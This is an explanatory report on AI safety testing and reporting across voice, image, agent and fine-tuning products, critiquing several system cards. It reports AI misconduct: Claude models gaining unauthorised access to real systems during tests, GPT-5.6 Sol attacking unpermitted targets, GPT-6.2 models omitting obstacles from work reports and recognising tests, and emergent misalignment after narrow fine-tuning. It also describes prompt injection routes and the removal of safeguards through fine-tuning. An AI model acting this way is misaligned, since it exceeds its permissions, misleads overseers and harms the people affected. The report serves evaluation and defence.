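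| Category | Recordings, old model | Recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
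| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

In the emotional reliance category, which concerns users who come to depend on the assistant for company or support, GPT-Live-1's score improved a great deal on the synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the recordings. A company that had tested only with text converted into speech would have reported improvement in every category.

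OpenAI notes that neither this fall nor the fall from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content for the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini is statistically significant. A small test can give that result even when the drop is real. A drop of six points at these levels would usually reach significance with about 300 recordings per model, so OpenAI probably had fewer than that for emotional reliance. If the drop is real, the share of poor answers rose by half, from 12% to 18%.

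The drop is a little more worrying because OpenAI built the set of recordings around cases that the older models had not handled ideally. Some of those poor answers were presumably bad luck that wouldn't recur on a second attempt, so a new model should tend to look better on the set even if it is no safer. For the same reason, some of the large gains elsewhere in the table may be exaggerated. OpenAI adds that the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

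OpenAI says the two sets disagree because the recordings often include ambiguous situations, longer histories and persistent attempts to push the model towards unsafe answers, while the synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks. This explanation fits emotional reliance well, because people seldom say that they are growing dependent on a chatbot, and a single constructed request poorly represents weeks of conversation.

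It is unclear, however, whether the model heard the recordings. The card says, "We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response". The model may have read the transcript, in which case this was a text test with unusually natural wording and did not cover accents, noise or tone. Or the model may have heard the audio, and the transcript was for the graders. The heading "voice-native" suggests that it heard the audio, but the order of the steps suggests that it read the transcript. The card is clear that in the synthetic set the speech served as audio input. Stating whether the transcripts of the recordings went to the model or to the graders would have resolved the ambiguity.

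OpenAI ran these tests with delegation on, so each score reflects both the voice model and the stronger text model behind it. The card's conclusion about severe risks, however, covers the voice models alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that they could not plausibly reach the High threshold "when operating without delegation". OpenAI skipped self-improvement tests because GPT-5.5 Thinking was more capable, which also makes sense mainly for the voice models alone. To assess the severe risks of the two models together, a reader has to look up the assessment of whichever model does the delegated work.

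That model can change. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra as one possible partner model. The July card has no scores for GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model. The API release also added support for telephone lines, which often carry a narrower range of frequencies than an app does. A developer running a telephone helpline would need to test GPT-Live-1 at telephone sound quality with the partner model they chose.

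Red teamers did examine some of the harder voice problems. They tested the models without system-level safeguards, first before any safety training and then in two further rounds. Their tests included childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but doesn't say how many people took part or how often they succeeded. The card also gives no results for the safeguards that interrupt an answer or end a call, which are the most distinctive part of the voice product. The 2024 card was better in this respect because it gave error rates for the classifier that stops voice imitation.

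The July results are also becoming outdated. OpenAI added an inaudible watermark to supported audio on July 31 so that people could identify it later, according to its *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). GPT-Live-1.1 replaced the voice model for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on October 15 and became available to developers in November, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026). OpenAI says the new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Both changes could affect safety, for example when a caller reads out an account number. OpenAI lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, which is the relevant one for anyone using that version.

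### Images as input

Testing whether a model responds safely to images is separate from testing whether it generates safe images. An uploaded image may contain the harmful request itself, or it may supply the context that makes an innocent question dangerous. In 2024, OpenAI covered GPT-4o's vision largely by referring to earlier system cards. It said it had evaluated text and vision and found no additional risks beyond those in its cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the image-reading version it had released months after the text model.

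The GPT-6 Astra card covers image input in three sentences and a table. OpenAI reused tests it had introduced with ChatGPT Agent, which combine text and images in requests that its policies forbid, and measured how often the model's replies were safe. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did worse on hate by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. A model that refused to discuss any photograph would get a perfect score on this measure. OpenAI checks for needless refusals elsewhere in the card, but the vision section has no figure for them, so a blind user who relies on the model to describe pictures can't tell from that section how often it will decline.

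Readers also need to know whether a test requires the model to look at the picture. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined six sets of test questions in which a model has to judge whether a situation is safe. In the chat part of one popular set, MSSBench, each request comes with both a safe and an unsafe picture. The unsafe pictures happened to be larger, so a rule that called a picture unsafe whenever one side was longer than 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. The rule beat four of seven commercial models and tied with two others, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%. On a corrected subset, the rule fell to chance, while Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

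On another test set, HoliSafe, Barrios and Barrios found that models could rank the safe and unsafe cases about as well from the request alone as with the picture. A company shouldn't present a score on such a set as evidence about vision, though the set isn't necessarily flawed, because real requests often reveal their purpose. A simple check is to rerun the test with a plain grey image in place of each picture. If the score barely changes, the test is mostly measuring how the model handles text.

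In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, and the picture shows someone standing on the track. When two small open models were asked to rate the scene, both gave it a higher risk score than a rail yard seen from above. But when they were asked the user's question, both recommended shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track. A test that asks a model to label pictures can therefore make it look much safer than it is in ordinary use, so testers should grade its ordinary answers too.

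Astra's image results will soon need replacing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers newer versions of Astra and Sol and is the place to start for anyone using GPT-6.2.

### Image generation and editing

A report on image generation has to separate what the model generates from what the filters let through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does this unusually well. Filters check the request before generation begins, and a monitoring model checks any uploaded images and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the product with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, in both its instant mode and a thinking mode that can reason and search the web first. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

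In instant mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures (22.0%) broke the rules, and the filters missed 27 of those (3.9%). In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 pictures (6.7%) broke the rules, and the filters missed 58 of those (12.5%). The share of attempts that ended safely was almost the same in instant mode (99.1%) and thinking mode (99.2%), even though the filters missed a larger share of the bad pictures in thinking mode.

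OpenAI attributes the lower rate of bad pictures to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. The bad pictures that remain may be subtler and harder for any filter to catch, which would explain at least part of the higher miss rate. Still, the two modes depend on different protections, which a report with only the final percentages would have hidden. If someone found a way around the thinking model's training, the filters behind it might stop less than readers would expect from the 99.2% figure.

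The test has two weaknesses. The company generated the 6,944 pictures by running the same 3,112 prompts repeatedly, so the larger number doesn't represent a wider range of requests. The grader is also an AI model, so any blind spot it shares with the monitor would make the results look better than they are.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares two models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts and breaks the results down by type of harm. Sunburst showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. None of these differences is statistically significant in the same kind of paired comparison as in the Larch example. The rate for Images 2.0 was only about 0.9% in its own card, so readers shouldn't compare percentages across cards when the prompts may have changed.

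The product relies on its filters much more for sexual prompts than for political ones. Sunburst produced safe pictures for 90.4% of political prompts, and the filters blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, it produced safe pictures for 10.4%, and the filters blocked 89.1%. Sexual content is therefore the first concern for anyone who offers the model with weaker filters. OpenAI limits the findings to the safeguard configurations it evaluated.

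Some of the categories are small. Both new models showed extremist pictures in 0.00% of tests, against 2.56% for Images 2.0. Those percentages would fit a set of 39 prompts with one failure by the older model. If so, the new models' true failure rate could still be around 7%. With a count next to each percentage, readers wouldn't have to infer the sample size.

A safety report should give separate results for photo editing, because the harm may depend on who is in the photo. In early January 2026, people on the social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry. A test that covered only new pictures of imaginary people could have missed the problem.

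OpenAI has a safeguard aimed at this in Images 2.5, where it analyses the uploaded picture and the written request together to look for malicious edits. But OpenAI's results don't separate edits from pictures made from scratch. They group compromising depictions of real people under "other", along with religious satire and attempts to get around the rules, and Sunburst's failure rate for that whole group was 1.64%. Readers therefore can't work out how often the product would undress someone in an uploaded photograph, which is probably what many people most wanted to know after January.

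OpenAI changed its approach to severe risks between the two cards. In April, it reasoned that image models posed no meaningful cyber risk because they can't write and run code. For biology, it tried to get Images 2.0 to draw guides to making dangerous substances and asked a bioweapons expert to check them. In a few cases, the pictures were accurate enough that they might have helped a novice, so OpenAI applied the precautions it uses for models with high biological capability.

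In September, OpenAI gave the newer models existing text tests for biology and cybersecurity and had them write their working and final answers inside a generated image. Neither model reached the High threshold in either area, though the company kept the biological precautions. Testing cyber capability is better than arguing that it must be absent. For biology, the new test doesn't replace the April one, which came closer to what a malicious user would want from an image generator. A model might do badly on exam questions, or garble the lettering in its answer, and still draw a clear and useful diagram of laboratory equipment.

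By November, people were making 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one image in 100,000 began with a prompt like those in the September test, a failure rate of 1.09% would let through more than 400 forbidden pictures a week. Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs, in which the movement may be unacceptable even if every frame looks acceptable. OpenAI has also published a card for that version, which readers can check to see whether the tests included moving pictures.

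### The same request in text, speech and images

GPT-4o's scores of 95% in text and 93% in audio came from putting the same requests in two forms. The method becomes more useful with more forms, provided that each one changes a single thing. Suppose Larch's team has 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones that sound similar. It needs both, or a model that refused everything would come out best. The team could present each request as:

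- typed text
- clean synthetic speech
- the same synthetic speech with street noise added
- a recording of a person making the request in their own words
- a photograph of the request written on paper

That comes to 3,000 answers. Comparing typed text with clean speech shows the effect of speaking, and comparing clean speech with noisy speech shows the effect of sound quality. Comparing typed text with the photograph shows whether the model treats words differently when they appear in a picture. The human recordings change both the voice and the wording, so the team should also transcribe each recording word for word and send the transcript to the text chat, which adds 600 answers. If the model fails on the recording but not on the transcript, something in the sound caused the failure. If it fails on both, the informal wording is the more likely cause, and the company may have a problem in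 typed chat too.

The design still leaves out requests that only make sense with a picture, like the question about the trains. For those, the team would pair one typed question with a safe photograph and a dangerous one, keep the two files the same size, and check whether the answer changes. The team would also need live calls to test interruptions, and should record how long the model kept talking after a safeguard should have stopped it, because the listener may hear the dangerous part before a filter ends the call.

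## Testing and reporting tools, computer use and agents

An agent can do damage directly, not just give bad advice, so testers need to check its actions as well as its writing. Readers also need to know which actions the test allowed.

### What changes when a model can act

Suppose someone asks Larch, the invented assistant from the earlier sections, to collect everything it can find about a private individual and share it as a spreadsheet. As a chatbot, Larch can refuse or answer. With control of a browser, it can also start and then stop, try and fail, or finish the job and apologise afterwards. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and the last message may be misleading, so testers should check the files, accounts and sent messages when the run ends. They should also note what the user could undo, since a draft email is easy to delete but a bank transfer may be impossible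 to recover.

Prompt injection can also work on a large scale. Anthropic points out that one hidden instruction in a public web page or shared document can affect any agent that reads it, so the attacker needn't choose a victim. The danger is greatest when the agent can both see private data and take actions, and testing tools one at a time can miss this. If Larch can search the web but has no private files, an attacker has little to steal. If it can read only files that the user wrote, it will rarely encounter a hidden instruction. When a user switches on both, a hidden instruction on a web page could cause Larch to leak private files, and neither test would have found this.

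Small errors also add up. If Larch got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time, and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or it may open the wrong customer's record at step 3 and carry out the remaining 97 steps correctly on that record. Single-step tests provide little evidence of how often either happens.

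Agents now work on long tasks. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a broader set of alignment tests that now includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

Some of those incidents happened during testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It added a fourth case that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet.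 As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models.

A report written at the time would have wrongly described the environment as isolated. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. Testers who switch safeguards off should check the network logs themselves and state in the report that they did.

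### What to report beside an agent result

For Larch's browser agent, the notes beside a score might look like this:

| What to name | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
| Tools | Browser and file downloads, no terminal |
| Permissions | Signed in to a test email account and a test bank account with a £500 payment limit |
| Surrounding software | Public version of the app on the test date, with its usual system prompt |
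| Approval steps | Larch must ask before it pays or sends anything; a simulated user approves every request |
| Safeguards | Page scanner on, action blocker off |
| Attempts | Ten runs per task; in attack tests, the attacker gets up to 100 tries |
| Limits and environment | One hour per run, on copies of real websites, with no internet access according to the network logs |

The software that passes the model's commands to the tools and feeds the results back, often called a harness or scaffold, can matter as much as the model. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the two changes together made tasks on one browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast. On launch day, the makers of Devin, another coding agent, were putting Astra into their own harness. A safety score from the new Codex doesn't automatically apply to Devin, even though both run Astra.

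Approval steps need explaining because most tests have no real person approving the agent's actions. A simulated user who rejects every suspicious request shows how safe the agent is with an attentive owner. One who approves everything, as in the table, shows what happens when the owner has approved so many requests that they've stopped reading them. Both results are useful, but they could differ widely, and readers can't tell from "the agent asks for confirmation" which test was run.

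The number of attempts can change a figure even more. If an attack on Larch works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and about a 63% chance in 100. A company could truthfully publish either 1% or 63%. The independence assumption is rough, since repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than these figures suggest. Reports should therefore give the success rate per attempt, the success rate across all the attempts allowed, and whether the attacker could adapt.

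A general note about test conditions helps but may not be enough. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.5 system card that the results in its system cards come from tests in an offline setting unless otherwise noted. For a browser agent, readers would also want to know whether it visited live websites or saved copies, and whether it was signed in to any accounts.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Few developers publish anything close to this. The best evidence is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026), which surveys what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025.

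The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, then applied their own criteria. An agent had to work towards broad goals with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could set up without programming, and it needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

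Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each was responsible for particular fields across all the agents, which helps with consistency, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The team resolved 37 disagreements by discussion. It also gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments.

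Eight of the fields concerned safety. Across the 30 agents, the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of missing entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The team found no internal safety results for 25 agents, although capability scores had been published for nine agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one.

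The team found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. It documented such testing for three others (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four in neither group. Some of these may be borderline cases like Breeze, HubSpot's platform for business agents. An outside firm had tried to break into Breeze, but HubSpot had not published the method or the results.

The Index is inconsistent about how many agents have their own system cards. In their findings, Staufer and colleagues list four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only that agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They may have meant the smaller count to exclude agents that share a card with a model, but they don't explain the difference in either passage. Anyone who quotes the number should also name the agents.

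These gaps can affect users, as in the case of Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. The researchers placed Comet in the top two of five levels of autonomy because it works on its own once a task begins and the user can't easily intervene. They found no safety tests specific to Comet, no third-party testing and no isolation of the agent from the rest of the user's system. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but not how it had tested Comet or what it had found. In 2025, outside security researchers discovered that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that a specially made link could extract data from services the user had connected.

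Perplexity may have run safety tests that it didn't publish. The Index could have missed them because it relies on public documents, and the researchers didn't test any agents themselves. They marked a field "None found" when they saw no information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They searched only in English and Mandarin. Still, a customer choosing a browser would have had the same public documents to rely on.

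The researchers recorded facts about each agent but not about the model inside it, so an agent with empty fields may still run on a heavily tested model. They also chose prominent products, which are probably better documented than the rest of the market, though they warn only that smaller agents may show different patterns. The counts are nearly a year old, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about agents since then.

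### ChatGPT agent as a product

Of the cards the Index lists, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* from July 2025 is the clearest example of a report on a product. OpenAI begins by describing the agent's components. The agent combines the web research of Deep Research with the remote browser of Operator, both earlier products. It also has a terminal with limited network access, for running code and making spreadsheets, and can connect to outside services like Google Drive.

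OpenAI then describes what had changed since the earlier products. It had already built controls for Operator's limited preview, and it added safeguards because the new agent would reach more people and had a terminal. A section on product-specific protections gives the details. This makes the card easier to check, because a reader can look for the protection that matches each new part. If OpenAI later gave the terminal full internet access, for instance, readers could easily see which part of the card no longer applied.

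Staufer and colleagues report that the tests cover forbidden requests, attempts to get around the rules, false statements, fairness, dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. They also report that the agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

OpenAI made its severe-risk decision about the launch as a whole. It treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This approach is sensible because a model that can explain a procedure and one that can search for supplies may each look tolerable in separate tests, while a product that combines these abilities might be more dangerous.

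A product report that gives one score for the whole agent doesn't show which part caused a failure. The product name also doesn't specify the setup, since "ChatGPT agent" covers both a user who has connected nothing and one who has connected years of company files. Staufer and colleagues point out that people use the same chat window for harmless questions and for actions on the web, and may not realise when a request will have real consequences. A report on such a product should give separate results for ordinary chat and agent tasks.

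### Claude Code and computer use without production safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a model instead of a product, but it includes tests of the model as an agent on two surfaces, Claude Code and computer use. In computer use, the model controls a computer through its screen and command line. Anthropic says at the outset that it ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

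In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains how it runs this kind of test. For Claude Code, it used 61 requests that the model should refuse, such as help with malicious software, and 61 that it should carry out, such as checking a website for weaknesses. It ran each one 10 times with the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt. The computer-use test had 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The results were:

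| Model | Claude Code, harmful requests refused | Claude Code, permitted requests completed | Computer use, harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Opus 5 looks no different from Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code results alone, but on computer use it refused 12 percentage points more of the harmful tasks, a gap unlikely to arise by chance with 112 tasks. Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate in Claude Code and one of the lower ones on computer use. However, the two tests differ in subject as well as surface, since the Claude Code requests all concern cybersecurity and the computer-use tasks don't. Anthropic would have to give the same requests on both surfaces to find out how much the surface matters.

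Sonnet 5's lead in Claude Code is also weaker than it looks. It completed fewer of the permitted requests, so it may just be more cautious overall. With only 61 different requests, a three-point gap could easily be luck.

For the computer-use figures, Anthropic averaged runs with and without extended reasoning for the Opus and Sonnet models but used only runs with reasoning for Mythos 5, so the setting might explain part of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The 99.82% completion rate doesn't match any whole number of failures in 610 runs (one failure would give 99.84%), so Anthropic probably left some runs out of the score, perhaps because of technical errors.

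Opus 5.5 was even more permissive, helping with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of any model Anthropic compared and refusing malicious requests at the lowest. The safeguards were off in these tests, so the results show how the model itself responds inside Anthropic's software. They don't measure how often a malicious customer would succeed, because production safeguards might stop many of the requests that the model accepts. But they suggest that Opus 5.5 depends more on those safeguards than earlier models did, which matters to anyone who runs it without them.

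A company can also test a model with some of its safety training removed. To measure whether Opus 5 could run a covert political campaign on simulated social media, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version with less training in refusing harmful requests. The ordinary version refused to take part. Anthropic ran each of two scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median scores at the hardest level, which were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. It judged that a real campaign would still need a lot of human direction.

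A determined person can run the campaign eight times and keep the best attempt, so the highest of the eight scores would be at least as relevant as the reported middle score.

### Prompt injection on each surface

Reports need to list prompt injection results separately for each surface because hidden instructions reach the agent by different routes. A coding agent may find them in a file or a program's output, a browser agent on a web page, and a computer-use agent anywhere on the screen. In its July card, Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browser use separately against attackers who adapt their methods. It reports that Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces and on tool use more generally.

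In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card. In the launch announcement, Anthropic shortened this to "more resistant than Opus 5", leaving out the possibility that some results were only similar. Anthropic also warns in the card's summary that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Developers should read that part of the card before treating the new model as better in every respect.

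Anthropic protects many of its products with probes, programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also have an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, an attack then has to get past both, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions.

Multiplying the failure rates of such layers gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose Larch, with its safeguards off, follows the hidden instruction on 40 of 1,000 malicious pages, and its page scanner, tested separately on the same pages, misses 100. If the failures were independent, about 4 pages would get past both. But an instruction subtle enough to get past Larch may also be subtle enough to get past the scanner, so all 40 pages could be among the 100. The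 true number could be anything from 0 to 40, and finding it requires running the whole system.

Larch's customers need the result for the whole system, while developers who supply their own protections through the API need the result with safeguards off. Both tests should include harmless pages to show how often the scanner interferes with ordinary browsing.

Comparisons between companies are harder because test conditions often differ. For its July card, Anthropic used a test built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government testers and other AI developers. Participants looked for attacks in 28 realistic scenarios, and the organisers selected 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards on.

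If Claude did better than a rival under those conditions, the result is fairly convincing, because any disadvantage was Claude's. If it did worse, readers can't tell whether the rival's model was stronger or a filter blocked the attacks. The percentages aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked on several models.

### Agent tests for GPT-6 Astra

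Anthropic groups its main agent tests by surface, while OpenAI mostly groups the agent tests in the GPT-6 Astra card by the kind of failure. OpenAI puts forbidden requests to an agent under "safe completions" and prompt injection under robustness. Most of the other agent tests are in a long chapter on alignment, including the workplace tests described in the first section. That chapter also tests whether Astra respects an automatic review of its actions, heeds warnings, and reports that its search tool is broken.

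This arrangement is good for finding out whether a model tends to overstep its instructions. It is less convenient for someone who wants to know whether Astra is safe in a browser, because the relevant evidence is scattered and the headings don't always identify a surface. One exception is the simulation OpenAI used to forecast misbehaviour, which was based on its internal use of Codex. Work by the company's own engineers is much more realistic than an invented task, but customers may set different kinds of tasks and grant different permissions.

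After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will attack targets it doesn't have permission to attack. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI presumably tested both models without safeguards, but the sentence specifies this only for Sol. If Astra's safeguards were on, they might explain part of the improvement. The announcement also doesn't give the number of runs alongside the 0% figure.

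Later cards in the same family don't all include the same safety topics. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has headings for forbidden requests to agents, prompt injection and the honeypot test, which uses a decoy target that the model should leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published 19 days earlier, has a heading for prompt injection but not for the other two. A note such as "not run for this update" or "see the Astra card" would explain the difference.

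*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newest results. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is another reason to grade an agent on what it did rather than on its own summary.

OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was in a test. Mowshowitz argues that tests will probably become more misleading as models get better at this, so a steady score means developers are losing ground. This is plausible, though a steady score doesn't prove it. Testers still have a reason to make simulated inboxes and websites as realistic as they can, and to report how often the model remarked that it was being tested.

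### Agents built on another company's model

Most agents in the Index come from companies that didn't train the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. When a company builds a booking agent on Claude and a travel agency sets it up for its customers, Anthropic, the agent's developer and the travel agency can each argue that one of the others should do the testing.

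The case for leaving safety testing to the model's developer is that only the developer can inspect the model closely and retrain it. Because many agents share a few models, a fix to one model could also protect dozens of products. Staufer and colleagues accept that this concentration may simplify evaluation. A small company that uses a model through an API may lack the staff and access to do comparable testing.

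The opposing case is that a model's developer can't test an agent it has never seen. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-relevant behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and rules as well as from the model's abilities, and that documents about the model alone could falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between models from several providers, and only the company that built such an agent can test each of those models with the agent's tools.

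Platforms often pass some of the work on to their customers, with some justification. A business that uses HubSpot's Breeze fills in templates, decides what will trigger the agent, and chooses whether its actions need approval, so HubSpot can't foresee every setup. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The business can't examine the model, though, and Staufer and colleagues report that platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce offer optional safeguards while disclosing little about the protections already built in.

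Most of these arguments are about different parts of the agent, so they conflict less than they seem to. The model's developer should test the model with common tools and publish results from tests with its own safeguards off, so that builders know what they are starting from. The builder should test the complete product in its default form, because it chose the harness and tools and is the first company able to run them all together. The customer should test any changes it makes, such as switching off approvals or connecting a payroll system.

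The last of these is the hardest, since a travel agency is unlikely to employ a red team. A builder could give customers a test kit to run whenever they change the settings, perhaps a fake inbox with a few injected messages and a fake payment account. Customers would also need to run it again if the model changed, but they may not know when that happens. Breeze, for example, selects among OpenAI's models automatically.

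## Testing and reporting fine-tuning and long contexts

A customer who fine-tunes a model changes its weights, whereas one who switches off an agent's approval steps changes the product around the model. A long context leaves the weights the same, but the model may read hundreds of times more text than it did in its safety tests. Companies sell fine-tuning and long contexts as ordinary features, and both can weaken refusals without anyone intending it.

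### How fine-tuning produces a new model

To fine-tune a model through an API, a customer uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The provider trains a copy of the model on these examples, adjusting its weights to make such answers more likely. It then hosts the copy under a new identifier. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50, and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

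After a model is fine-tuned, the developer's published safety results describe only the original model, and the customer usually has no way of knowing how much the extra training changed the weights.

In 2023, two groups showed that fine-tuning on very little data can undo safety training. Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (2024). The tuned models complied with requests for malware and hate speech. Pelrine and colleagues reported that 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove core safeguards from GPT-4.

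The finding about harmless data is more awkward because it affects customers who have done nothing wrong. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to more than 30%.

### What harmless and narrow training can do

Later work supports the finding on harmless data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which about 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. OpenAI tells customers to expect better performance from datasets of about this size, so a customer who follows its guide could lose some of the model's safety training without doing anything unusual.

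In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on school maths problems, sentiment labelling and computer code. Attacks on both succeeded more often afterwards, and more often still when the researchers added harmful examples to the data. The format of the data may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier search for the harmless examples that most weaken safety, which turned up lists, bullet points and mathematical formats. A firm training a model to write bulleted summaries would have little reason to suspect a safety problem.

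*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation, finding that models tuned on harmless data can still recognise a harmful request but have become more willing to answer requests of every kind. This is plausible, since task data consists almost entirely of questions followed by helpful answers. The finding also means that a tester who asks the tuned model to label requests as safe or unsafe may find nothing wrong. The image models that rated a person on a railway track as a risk but then recommended shutter speeds had a similar problem.

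Much of this evidence comes from small open models, some of them released in 2023, and the rates may be quite different for a current commercial model. They can also differ between two fine-tuned copies of the same model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that seemingly trivial changes to the training setup shifted safety scores, so a good score for one tuned copy is weak evidence about another.

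Narrow training can also change behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, then asked it unrelated questions. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. One such answer was that humanity should be subject to AI. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

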